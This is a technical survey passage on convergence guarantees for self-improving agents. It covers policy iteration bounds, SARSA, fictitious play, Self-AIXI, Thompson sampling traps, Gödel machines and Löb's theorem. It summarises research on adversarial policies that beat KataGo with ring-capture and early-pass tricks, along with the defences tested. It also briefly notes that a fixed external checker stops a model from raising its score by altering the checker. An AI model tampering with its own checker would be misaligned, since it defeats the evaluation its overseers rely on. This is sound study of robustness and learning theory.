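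$$\text{gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu \bar A}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2\gamma\,\delta\,\mu^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first term is the improvement if the new policy visits the same states as the old one, and the second is a correction for the difference in states visited. The correction contains μ² because the agent reaches unfamiliar states only after following the candidate at least once, which happens in proportion to μ, and the candidate's effect on its choices there is also proportional to μ. If $\bar A$ is positive, a small enough μ therefore guarantees an improvement.

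The guarantee makes improvement slower. For the policy that always stays in A, the candidate "go" has an advantage of 8, so $\bar A$ and δ are both 8. The bound is largest at μ = 1/36, which guarantees a gain of about 1.1. The actual gain at this μ is about 1.8, while switching completely would gain 8.

Behzadian and colleagues apply this bound to what they call recursive self-improvement. Their model solves Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly editing a candidate solution. Before each edit, an internal evaluator runs a fixed number of recurrent steps to estimate how good the current grid is. The model is never given a solved example, and its rewards come from an automatic checker that tests the grid against the rules.

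The evaluator is inexact partly because it stops after *n* steps. If each step is a contraction with factor *L*, the bound on this part of the error shrinks in proportion to *L*ⁿ. With *L* = 0.9, going from 2 steps to 16 reduces the bound to about 23% of its earlier value. The rest of the error comes from the limits of the network and its training, and more steps don't remove it.

Mixing also multiplies both the harm from evaluation errors and the expected gain by μ. If the error in the candidate's advantage is larger than its estimated advantage, no choice of μ guarantees an improvement. The harm from errors scales with μ only if the estimated advantages average exactly zero under the old policy, a condition the paper's experiments satisfied only approximately. Otherwise, part of the error remains however small μ is.

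The experiments support the contraction more than the mixing. The researchers trained the evaluator with 2 steps and then ran it with 16. Enforcing the contraction reduced a measure of instability in its estimates from 0.156 to 0.038. Success on easy 4 by 4 puzzles was 90.7% with the contraction and 93.3% without it, a difference well within the variation between the three training runs. The method solved 4% of 9 by 9 puzzles, while three standard reinforcement learning algorithms solved none.

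No experiment varied μ by itself. The theorem covers only one improvement step and does not account for compressing each mixture into a single network, as the implementation does, so it is unknown whether the guarantee holds over a long run of updates. The checker also stays fixed and outside the loop, so the model cannot improve its score by changing the checker.

### SARSA and fading exploration

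Policy iteration separates evaluation from improvement, while SARSA does both at once from experience. Because SARSA is on-policy, its targets reflect the agent's exploratory actions. Proving that SARSA finds the optimum therefore requires a condition on how exploration fades, which the Q-learning theorem does not need.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, gave such a proof for tables. Besides the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration, the agent's policy must become greedy in the limit. Their proof writes SARSA's target as the Q-learning target plus an extra term,

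$$\gamma\,\big[\,Q(s',a') - \max_b Q(s',b)\,\big],$$

where $a'$ is the next action. This term is zero whenever $a'$ is greedy, so its average size tends to zero as exploration fades, provided that the table stays bounded. To show that it does, the proof compares SARSA with two Q-learners that update the same entries in the same order. One uses the maximum over next actions and the other uses the minimum, and SARSA's entries always lie between theirs. A small extension of the theorem by Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh then allows for an extra error that vanishes over time.

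One suitable schedule is to take a random action with probability *c*/*n* on the *n*-th visit to a state, with *c* between 0 and 1. The probability tends to zero slowly enough that exploration never stops, though it becomes very rare. With *c* = 0.5, the agent takes about seven random actions in its first million visits to a state, so it may go a very long time without retrying an action that looked bad early on.

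With the same schedule, Q-learning has a stronger guarantee than the 1992 theorem provides, because the agent's behaviour becomes optimal too.

If exploration continues at a fixed rate, SARSA still converges, but to different values. Singh and colleagues prove this for agents that choose the action they rank highest with one fixed probability, the second-highest with another, and so on. SARSA then converges to the best policy among those that explore this way. In their three-state example, one action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9 if the agent always acts optimally afterwards. If half of its later actions are exploratory, the first action risks a serious mistake, and its value drops to 58.6, below the second action's 58.8.

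An agent that is greedy from the start has neither guarantee. Singh and colleagues point out that such agents have still done well, and that one of them was the world's best backgammon program at the time. That program learned by playing against itself, so its opponent changed whenever it did.

### Q-learning against an opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, minimax Q-learning meets the requirement that the world's probabilities stay the same, even when the opponent is learning. Its table has an entry for each state and each *pair* of actions, one for each player. Given the state and both actions, the probabilities of the reward and next state are fixed. The opponent's learning affects only how often each pair occurs.

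The learner also changes the target, replacing the maximum over the next state's entries with the value of the game that has those entries as its payoff table. This value is the highest average payoff the learner can guarantee, whatever the opponent does, by choosing its actions with suitable probabilities.

The update is still a contraction after this change. Suppose every payoff in one table is within *d* of the corresponding payoff in another. A strategy that guarantees *v* in the first then guarantees at least *v* − *d* in the second, and vice versa, so the two values differ by at most *d*. Multiplying by the discount factor reduces this bound to γ*d*, just as in ordinary Q-learning. Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, derive convergence in such games from a general theorem. The theorem reduces the problem to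 showing that a simpler method converges when it updates every entry at once. Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, adds an analysis for a finite number of steps.

The learner must be able to see the opponent's actions, and every pair of actions must keep occurring. Even then, it learns the payoff it can guarantee against any opponent, which may be less than it could win against a particular one. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, that strategy breaks even on average, while always playing paper would win every round.

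### Improvement that goes in circles

Many self-play methods look for a policy that beats the current opponent, usually a copy of the program itself, rather than computing a safe strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock. A program that starts with rock and keeps switching to the best response is back at rock after three improvements, even though each version always beats the previous one.

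The policy improvement theorem does not apply to self-play because the opponent changes each round. In a fixed MDP, a policy that is better than its predecessor is also at least as good as every earlier policy. In self-play, a policy that beats its predecessor can lose to an earlier one, just as scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors loses to rock.

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player plays the best response to how often the opponent has used each action so far, instead of to the opponent's latest move. Suppose both players open with rock and repeat their last move when two moves are equally good responses. They then play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. The moves keep cycling, but each run makes up a smaller share of the history. After 46 rounds, the shares of rock, paper and scissors are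 22%, 33% and 46%. After about 15,000 rounds, all three are within one percentage point of a third.

Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, review the theory behind this result. Julia Robinson proved that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the frequencies of players' actions in fictitious play converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A later proof starts with a continuous-time version and shows that the total amount players could gain by switching to best responses shrinks to zero in a zero-sum game. It then uses the same total to show that the original step-by-step process converges. Fictitious play also converges when all players have the same payoffs.

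Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge in other games. In one version of his example, two players each choose a number from 1 to 3. The first scores a point if the numbers match. The second scores a point if their number comes right after the first player's in the cycle 1, 2, 3, 1. Otherwise neither scores, so the game is not zero-sum. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each number a third of the time.

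If both players start with 1 and repeat their last choice when there is a tie, the first player chooses 1 for 3 rounds, 2 for 11, 3 for 31, 1 for 73, 2 for 164 and 3 for 359. Each run is more than twice as long as the one before, so it is longer than all earlier runs combined. At the end of every long run, the latest number makes up about 60% of the first player's history, so the frequencies keep cycling and never converge. The players follow the same rule as in rock-paper-scissors, and only the payoffs differ.

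Even where fictitious play succeeds, its guarantee applies only to the average of all past play. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest move is always a single predictable choice, so an opponent who knows the rule for choosing it can beat it. This matters for self-play programs because developers normally keep the latest version and discard the average.

### Testing self-play in Go

Go is a favourable place to look for a good limit because it is zero-sum and programs trained by self-play are far stronger than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. A search explores possible continuations and usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training then teaches the network to imitate the result of the search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*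 that each training step is meant to act as a policy improvement. But the theorem does not cover this training, because the network's values are approximate and its opponent changes.

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. The first won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers blocked this strategy with a simple rule and trained another adversary, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until one move before the capture.

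The new adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it still loses to human amateurs, so its victories do not reflect general skill at Go. The results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle at a superhuman level. Earlier work by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles matter less in games like Go as players get stronger. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

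KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost all 50 test games against a retrained network that used only a little search. After further training, the adversary began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. For the first new defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case KataGo's architecture caused the weakness. The table shows results from both studies for attacks based on rings of stones. More search steps generally make a program harder to beat.

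| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo after the first defence, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with more defensive training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more defensive training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
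| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows are not a controlled comparison. The defences made attacks harder. For example, a separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round experiment at 512 search steps, but only 4% at 4,096. Attackers also found a weakness that did not involve rings. One of them beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 steps by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit.

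In the nine-round experiment, the program improved steadily by one standard, since each new version, given a modest amount of search, typically beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the last version was still vulnerable to the next attacker, whose ring differed in ways that humans find minor. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, which limited the number of rounds.

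Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that they all misjudge. This is more like the greedy Q-learner that never tries "go" than Shapley's endless cycle. The evidence is indirect, since the transformer also learned by self-play and no experiment compared it with a program trained another way. The weakness could instead come from neural networks more generally. One proposed remedy, which neither study tested in Go, is to train against a varied population of strategies so that the program meets opponents unlike itself.

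## An incomplete proof for agents in general environments

One way to allow for opponents that learn is to drop the fixed MDP and let each observation depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment can then contain other learners, hidden rooms or a machine that wears out. The closest attempt to prove that a self-improving agent does well in such environments is for Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own behaviour and improves on the predicted behaviour one action at a time. The convergence proof depends on a condition that Self-AIXI's inventors conjectured but did not prove.

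### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a model of ideal behavior in an unknown environment. An environment here is any rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given the agent's full history of actions, observations and rewards. AIXI considers, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer program can generate. It gives each environment ν a starting weight *w*(ν), which is larger for environments with shorter programs. If the shortest program for an environment has 20 bits, the environment's weight is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

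After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the agent's latest observation, and rescales the weights. The mixture ξ is the weighted average of the environments' predictions. AIXI takes the action with the highest value in ξ, assuming it will also act optimally at every later step. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly.

The learning half of AIXI has a strong guarantee that, with probability 1, its predictions for the entire future converge to the true ones. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem in 1962, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reviews it. If the true environment is μ, the mixture gives every history at least *w*(μ) times its true probability. Predictions that stayed wrong would push the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true one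 toward zero, so the predictions must eventually become right. The environment need not be stationary or ever return to an earlier state.

But the theorem covers only what happens under the policy the agent follows. The mixture's predictions about actions the agent never takes can stay wrong forever, as the greedy Q-learner's entry for "go" did.

### An agent that predicts itself

AIXI does all its planning from scratch at every step. Programs such as MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, save effort by training a network to predict the moves that their own search will choose. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, took this idea to its extreme. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a second mixture, over policies that it might be following:

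$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

Here $h$ is the history and $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ is the weight of policy π. Bayes' rule updates these weights from the agent's own actions, so ζ is a model of the agent's behaviour. Self-AIXI then takes

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

the action with the highest value in the mixture ξ if the self-model ζ chooses all the later actions.

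This resembles one round of policy iteration, except that the agent never stops to evaluate a policy. It improves its action by one step of planning, and the improved action becomes data for the self-model. Meulemans and colleagues describe how these improvements can accumulate. At first the agent plans one step ahead. Once the self-model has learned to predict that behaviour, planning one step ahead with it is equivalent to planning two steps ahead, and so on.

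Catt and colleagues also tested a practical approximation in five small games and mazes. They compared two agents that each searched 500 simulated futures before every action. One agent chose its later moves in the simulations at random, and the other used a learned self-model to predict them. The self-model helped in three tasks, including a maze where the average reward near the end was 1.08 with it and −1.0 without it. The other two tasks showed no significant difference. Each result comes from a single run of 10,000 steps, and both agents searched well beyond one step, so the experiment does not test the convergence theorem.

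### The convergence argument

In work on AIXI, values are multiplied by 1 − γ, so they lie between 0 and 1 if rewards do. The argument has four steps, and the first three use only values in the mixture ξ.

The first step shows that the self-model becomes accurate. If the agent's true policy $\pi_S$ is one of the policies in the mixture, then ζ gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The 1962 theorem therefore also applies to the agent's actions. Let $D(h)$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that ζ and $\pi_S$ give to the same future event. The average of $D(h)$ over the histories that the agent produces tends to zero.

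The second step shows that the one-step gain vanishes. This gain is

$$g(h) = \max_a Q^\zeta(h,a) - V^\zeta(h),$$

the amount by which the best single action beats the self-model's prediction. By the policy improvement theorem, always acting like $\pi_S$ is worth at least as much as doing so once, so $g(h) \le V^{\pi_S}(h) - V^\zeta(h)$. (Catt and colleagues treat always and once as equal here, which is not true in general, but the inequality is enough.) Two policies that lead to nearly the same future have nearly the same value, so $g(h)$ is at most $D(h)$ and also tends to zero on average.

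The third step has to turn "no one-step gain" into "near-optimal". Let $\Delta(h) = V^*(h) - V^\zeta(h)$ be the shortfall, the difference between the optimal value and the value the agent expects from its own behaviour. For every history,

$$\Delta(h) \;\le\; g(h) + \gamma\, \max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid h,a)\, \Delta(hae),$$

where $e$ is the next observation and reward, and $hae$ is the history after them. If the gain were at most β after *every* history, the contraction argument would finish the proof, because the largest shortfall could not exceed β/(1 − γ). But the self-model becomes accurate only along the path that the agent takes. The maximum in the inequality covers every action, including ones that the agent never tries.

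Catt and colleagues therefore add a condition. They call a policy "sensible off-policy" if, from some time on,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae)\Big] \;\le\; c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h')\big] \qquad\text{for some } c < \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the agent's own next action, and the averages are over the histories that the agent would produce in ξ. In words, no action the agent might take next can leave it, on average, more than 1/γ times as far below the optimum as the action it does take. This factor is 1.11 for γ = 0.9 and only 1.01 for γ = 0.99.

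With this condition, the average shortfall at one step is at most β plus γ*c* times the average shortfall at the next. Since γ*c* is less than 1, the average shortfall is at most β/(1 − γ*c*) and tends to zero as β does. At γ = 0.9 and *c* = 1.05, an average gain of 0.001 limits the average shortfall to about 0.018.

The last step replaces averages over the mixture with averages over the true environment. The mixture gives each history at least *w*(μ) times its true probability, so this change multiplies the average shortfall by at most 1/*w*(μ). For an environment with a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10³⁰. The factor doesn't affect the limit, but it makes the resulting time bound too large to be useful.

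The result is that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI *by the standard of the mixture*. Catt and colleagues extend this to rewards in the true environment with a second assumption about untried actions, that ξ also learns what would happen under AIXI's policy while the agent follows its own. They conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the sensible off-policy condition except in some exotic classes of environments.

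### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

The first step assumed that the policy mixture contains the agent's own policy. Catt and colleagues named this as a limitation and left the search for suitable classes to later work. Wyeth raised the assumption as the first of two objections to the proof in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (July 2025).

The proof requires a fixed point, a class that already contains the policy of the agent built from it. Adding the agent's policy to an existing class does not work, because the addition changes the self-model and therefore the values of actions, which can change what the agent does. The added policy may then no longer be the agent's own.

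Ordinary programs cannot easily supply one, because a program that could predict its own output could also do the opposite of what it predicted. Suppose a program gets a yes-or-no prediction of whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and it outputs 0 if the prediction is yes and 1 if it is no. If the prediction is the same every time, it is false.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano solved this problem in 2015 with the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of this kind about programs that can themselves consult it. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. In the example, it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such oracles exist. No program can compute one exactly, but for some of these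 oracles, a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answers, although it gives no bound on their error.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) closed the first gap in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* by using a reflective oracle to build a policy class that contains Self-AIXI. The class consists of all policies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. The program for Self-AIXI queries the oracle to find which action has the higher value and randomises when two actions tie. Meulemans and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time, and also proposed a different kind of oracle.

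If several Bayesian players know the rules of a repeated game and draw their hypotheses about each other from this same class, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Unlike the guarantee for fictitious play, this one isn't limited to zero-sum games or games with shared payoffs. But it requires every player to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for separate people but sensible for an agent that predicts only itself.

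### Sink or swim

Wyeth's second objection is to the off-policy condition, which he calls "inscrutable" and says "essentially assumes the conclusion". His example, which he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor, is an agent on an island that would like to reach a better island nearby. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but Self-AIXI relies on a prediction of whether it will swim rather than a plan to do so.

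The example has no numbers, so suppose staying is worth 0.5, jumping and swimming 1, and jumping and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability *p*, it expects jumping to be worth *p*. If *p* is below 0.5, the agent stays, so it never observes itself in the water and never learns that it would have swum.

The agent may not work this out even as it learns about itself. To see why, suppose that it knows the environment and that its self-model contains only three hypotheses about its own policy.

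| Hypothesis | On the island | In the water | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | always stays | swims | 0.5 |
| Restless sinker | jumps 10% of the time | sinks | 0.3 |
| Restless swimmer | jumps 10% of the time | swims | 0.2 |

To value jumping, the agent must predict what it would do after a jump. Under the cautious hypothesis it never jumps, so a jump would rule that hypothesis out. Only the two restless hypotheses would remain, and the probability of swimming would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. Jumping is therefore worth 0.4, and the agent stays.

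Each time the agent stays, the weights of both restless hypotheses shrink by the same factor relative to the cautious one. After 50 steps the agent is 99.5% sure that it is cautious. This is correct, because it always stays and would swim if it were in the water. But its estimate of *p* is still exactly 0.4. Although the agent's true policy is in its class, its self-model converges, and its one-step gain vanishes, it earns 0.5 forever, while AIXI would jump and earn 1.

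The off-policy condition excludes this case. The payoffs above are values at the moment of choice, so one step later, in the water, swimming is worth 1/γ, or 1.11 at γ = 0.9. The shortfall after a jump is then (1 − 0.4) × 1.11, about 0.67. After staying, the agent could still have had 1 and expects about 0.5, so the shortfall is 0.5. The ratio of the first shortfall to the second is 1.33, which is above the limit of 1.11. For any *p*, the ratio is 2(1 − *p*)/γ, which is below 1/γ only if *p* is above 0.5. An agent that meets the condition therefore expects to swim more often than not, and would not stay. In this example, Wyeth is right that the condition assumes the conclusion.

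The problem does not appear in the original paper because Catt and colleagues define the value of an action with the weights that the policies had *before* that action. The cautious hypothesis therefore keeps its weight of 0.5 when the agent considers jumping, and it predicts swimming. Jumping would be worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the agent would jump. Wyeth and colleagues regard the formula as a mistake because it conflicts with the rest of the paper. The convergence proof needs the updated weights, since only they make the self-model's value equal to the average value of the actions it predicts. Using these weights makes the second step of the proof valid, but the agent then stays on the island.

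The conjecture now looks doubtful for universal agents too. Meulemans and colleagues adapt the theorem to agents that predict both actions and observations with a single mixture. They state that the off-policy condition fails when this mixture weights all programs by their length, as AIXI's mixture over environments does. Like Wyeth and colleagues, they say no one has proved the condition for any particular class.

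### Trusting one's later actions

Having the agent plan to swim, as AIXI would, is an obvious remedy, but it has a drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI treats all its later actions as its own free choices, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions, like the one that stays on the island, can learn from experience that it misbehaves in those rooms and stay out.

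Wyeth looked for an assumption that would keep this ability and still guarantee good behaviour when the agent is in control. His agent looks one step ahead, like Self-AIXI, but uses a single mixture over its actions and observations together, built with a reflective oracle. If this agent were certain of the environment and certain that it would go on choosing its actions in the same way, it would satisfy the Bellman equations and be optimal. He proposed that near-certainty is enough. For an environment without randomness, his theorem states that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that an agent whose beliefs give at least 1 − δ of their weight to

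- the true environment, together with
- its own true policy

falls short of the optimum by at most ε. Under further assumptions, including a unique best action at every step, the agent would stay that close forever.

Unlike the off-policy condition, this assumption is easy to understand. It requires only that the agent know what kind of agent it is, not that its behaviour already be nearly optimal. If true, the theorem would have justified the step from local to global improvement.

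Wyeth later added a note that the theorem "is currently broken". The proof replaces the values of the agent's later choices with maxima over all actions, but the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take. He suggests that a specially chosen reflective oracle might repair the proof, though he does not think the theorem is true as stated.

The three hypotheses about the swimmer support his doubt. If the cautious hypothesis starts with a weight of 99.9999% and the restless ones split the rest in the same ratio of 3 to 2, the agent knows its policy almost perfectly, and δ is one in a million. But a jump would still rule out the cautious hypothesis, so *p* is still 0.4 and the agent still stays. No δ above zero is small enough, so the theorem fails for mixtures like this one. An agent can be nearly certain about what it will do and still have no reliable belief about what it would do after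 taking an action it didn't expect to take.

Meulemans and colleagues avoid the off-policy condition by making the agent plan further ahead as time passes. A planner with horizon *k* chooses its next *k* actions itself and relies on the self-model only after that. In the simple island example, *k* = 2 is enough, because the agent chooses both the jump and the swim. Suppose the crossing takes ten strokes, and the agent expects to make each one with probability 0.9 and otherwise sink. With *k* = 1, jumping is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so the agent stays. With *k* = 5, it chooses the jump and four strokes, leaving six to the self-model, so jumping is worth 0.53 and the agent jumps.

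A horizon that grows without limit eventually covers a crossing of any length. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents then come arbitrarily close to the best behaviour given their beliefs, provided their mixtures contain the true combination of agent and environment and never give an action zero probability. But as the horizon grows, the agent must do more and more of the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to replace.

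### Q-learning's conditions in a world without restarts

Q-learning would solve the island problem, for reasons that show which parts of its theorem Self-AIXI lacks. Q-learning's target for "jump" uses the maximum value over the next actions, so once the agent has tried both swimming and sinking often enough, the entry for "jump" reflects the better of the two, however often the agent has drowned. Self-AIXI's value instead uses the action the agent expects to take next, much as SARSA's target uses the next action the agent actually takes.

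The loss of repeated visits matters more, because an agent that distinguishes whole histories never sees the same one twice, since each is longer than the last. The two mixtures compensate by applying what was learned earlier to new histories, but their guarantees apply only to the path the agent follows. Wyeth notes that if the agent had a small fixed chance of taking each action, its estimated action values would converge to the true values. This assumption ensures that the agent keeps trying every action, much as the visiting condition ensures that Q-learning keeps updating every table entry.

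Q-learning's starting table also loses all influence, while a Bayesian agent's starting weights can determine what behavior it converges to. Meulemans and colleagues give an example with two learners who repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each learner cares only about the current round and starts with some weight on the hypothesis that the other will copy its move. Let *m* be the probability of endless defection under the learner's other hypotheses. The learners converge to cooperation if the starting weight is above *m*/(1 + *m*) and to defection if it is below. With *m* = 0.25, the threshold is 0.2, so a starting weight of 0.21 leads to cooperation and 0.19 leads to defection.

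More generally, an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster, and if it never changes its behaviour, it will never observe anything that contradicts this belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, every deterministic policy is the best response to some set of beliefs that the agent's experience never contradicts. So even if an agent converges to the best behaviour given its beliefs, this guarantees little about the rewards it will collect unless something forces it to test those beliefs.

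The Q-learning theorem also assumes that mistakes are recoverable. To learn the value of sinking, the Q-learner must drown infinitely often, and someone must put it back on the island each time.

### Exploration and fatal traps

Asymptotic optimality is a stronger goal than matching AIXI. It requires the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value in the *true* environment to tend to zero, whichever environment in the class that is. AIXI does not achieve this in such general classes. Suppose the agent trusts itself to swim but believes there is a 60% chance that the sea is deadly. Jumping is worth 0.4, so AIXI stays on the island forever, even if the sea is safe.

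A Thompson sampling agent explores more. It draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The length of each period depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the agent must follow a plan for 44 steps to cover 99% of its discounted future. Wyeth and colleagues show that, with a reflective oracle, agents of this kind belong to the class they learn about. As the periods lengthen in a suitable way, the average gap to the optimum tends to zero. Several such agents in the same unknown game converge to approximate best responses to one another.

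On the island, the agent has a 40% chance at each draw of picking the hypothesis that the sea is safe and jumping in. If the sea is safe, it soon reaches the better island. If the sea is deadly, the agent learns nothing by staying, so the chance of jumping stays at 40%. Its probability of surviving ten draws is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

Exploring less often does not solve the problem. If an agent tries a suspect action with probability 1/*t* at each step *t* from 2 onward, the chance that it has not tried the action by step *n* is 1/*n*. This tends to zero, so if the action is fatal, the agent is certain to die eventually. If the probability is 1/*t*² instead, the agent has an even chance of never trying the action. It may then avoid a fatal action, but it may also never discover that a safe action is valuable.

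Catt and colleagues chose AIXI as their target partly because of this conflict. They cite a 2021 paper by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter, which found that agents satisfying stricter forms of asymptotic optimality "die with certainty". These forms require the gap, or its average over time, to vanish with probability 1. An agent that must find the optimum in every environment has to test any action that might lead to it, and in some environments such an action is a trap.

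An agent that drowns still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the definition compares it with the best policy *from its present situation*. Once the agent has drowned, every policy has value 0, so the gap between the agent's policy and the best one is zero.

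## Impossibility results for agents that rewrite themselves

Q-learning changes its table but never its update rule, and Self-AIXI likewise keeps one method of choosing actions. An agent that edits its own code can also change the rule. Its computer still executes every instruction in the same way, so a fixed map takes each state of its memory to the next, but this map is not a contraction. Two programs that differ by one bit can behave completely differently, and no counterpart of the Bellman equation defines a state that both should approach. Most attempts at a guarantee therefore focus on the gate, the test for whether to accept an edit.

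### The Gödel machine

The strictest condition for accepting a rewrite is a mathematical proof that it is useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has found such a proof. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, and a rewrite may replace either. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (Schmidhuber, 2005), a shorter account, gives Q-learning as an example of the starting solver.

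The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each instruction, the machine's own initial code, and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also define a utility function *u*, such as the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher tries out small programs that build a proof line by line and write a candidate rewrite. Every line must be an axiom, a recorded fact about the machine's memory, or a consequence of earlier lines, so the searcher can't produce an invalid proof. A single "switch bit" determines whether the machine runs the rewrite, and the search succeeds when a proof ends with the target theorem

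$$u(\text{present state, switch bit } 1) \;>\; u(\text{present state, switch bit } 0).$$

With the switch bit at 0, the machine keeps its current code, which includes the proof searcher. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite is worth 15, and searching for another hour is worth 16 on average after subtracting the reward lost to the delay. The target theorem is false, and the machine keeps searching. If further search is worth only 14, the theorem is true, and the machine switches if it finds the proof. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal because it beats every alternative the unmodified machine could have reached, including waiting.

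This optimality theorem applies only to rewrites that the machine carries out, and it doesn't guarantee that the machine will carry out any. Suppose the starting solver is the greedy Q-learner in the two-state world, which always stays in A and earns 10. If the axioms specify what "go" does, a short proof shows that going is worth 18. If they don't specify its effect at all, no such proof exists, and the machine can earn 10 forever without violating the theorem. The designers could add a probability distribution over the possible effects of "go". That might make it provable that trying it is worthwhile on average, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurate the distribution is.

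Better axioms can't remove the problem entirely. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited time must ignore improvements it can't prove useful, and that a real machine must also ignore those whose proofs are too long to find. He argues that without a proof "humans cannot do much either", but engineers regularly adopt changes that have passed tests without being proved useful.

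The Gödel machine's main advantage over earlier designs is that it can speed up its own proof search. Marcus Hutter's AIXI(t,l), a computable relative of AIXI, uses a fixed proof searcher that examines every proof up to some length *L* before the agent first acts. This takes time proportional to *L* · 2^*L*, or about 10³⁰⁴ steps for proofs of up to 1,000 bits. A Gödel machine could replace such a searcher with a faster one, but its original searcher would first have to find a proof that the replacement is better.

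### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An agent that replaces its own proof searcher has to judge the decisions the new one will make. Löb's theorem, from 1955, makes this difficult. It states that if a system can prove □*P* → *P*, where □*P* means "the system has a proof of *P*", then it can prove *P*. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are correct, because it would then be able to prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

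The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *P*". If the system proves *L*, it can check that proof and so also prove □*L*, the statement that *L* has a proof. Together these give *P*. The system can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □*L* → □*P*. If it can also prove □*P* → *P*, it obtains □*L* → *P*, which is equivalent to *L*. It has now proved *L*, so it can also prove □*L*, and *P* follows.

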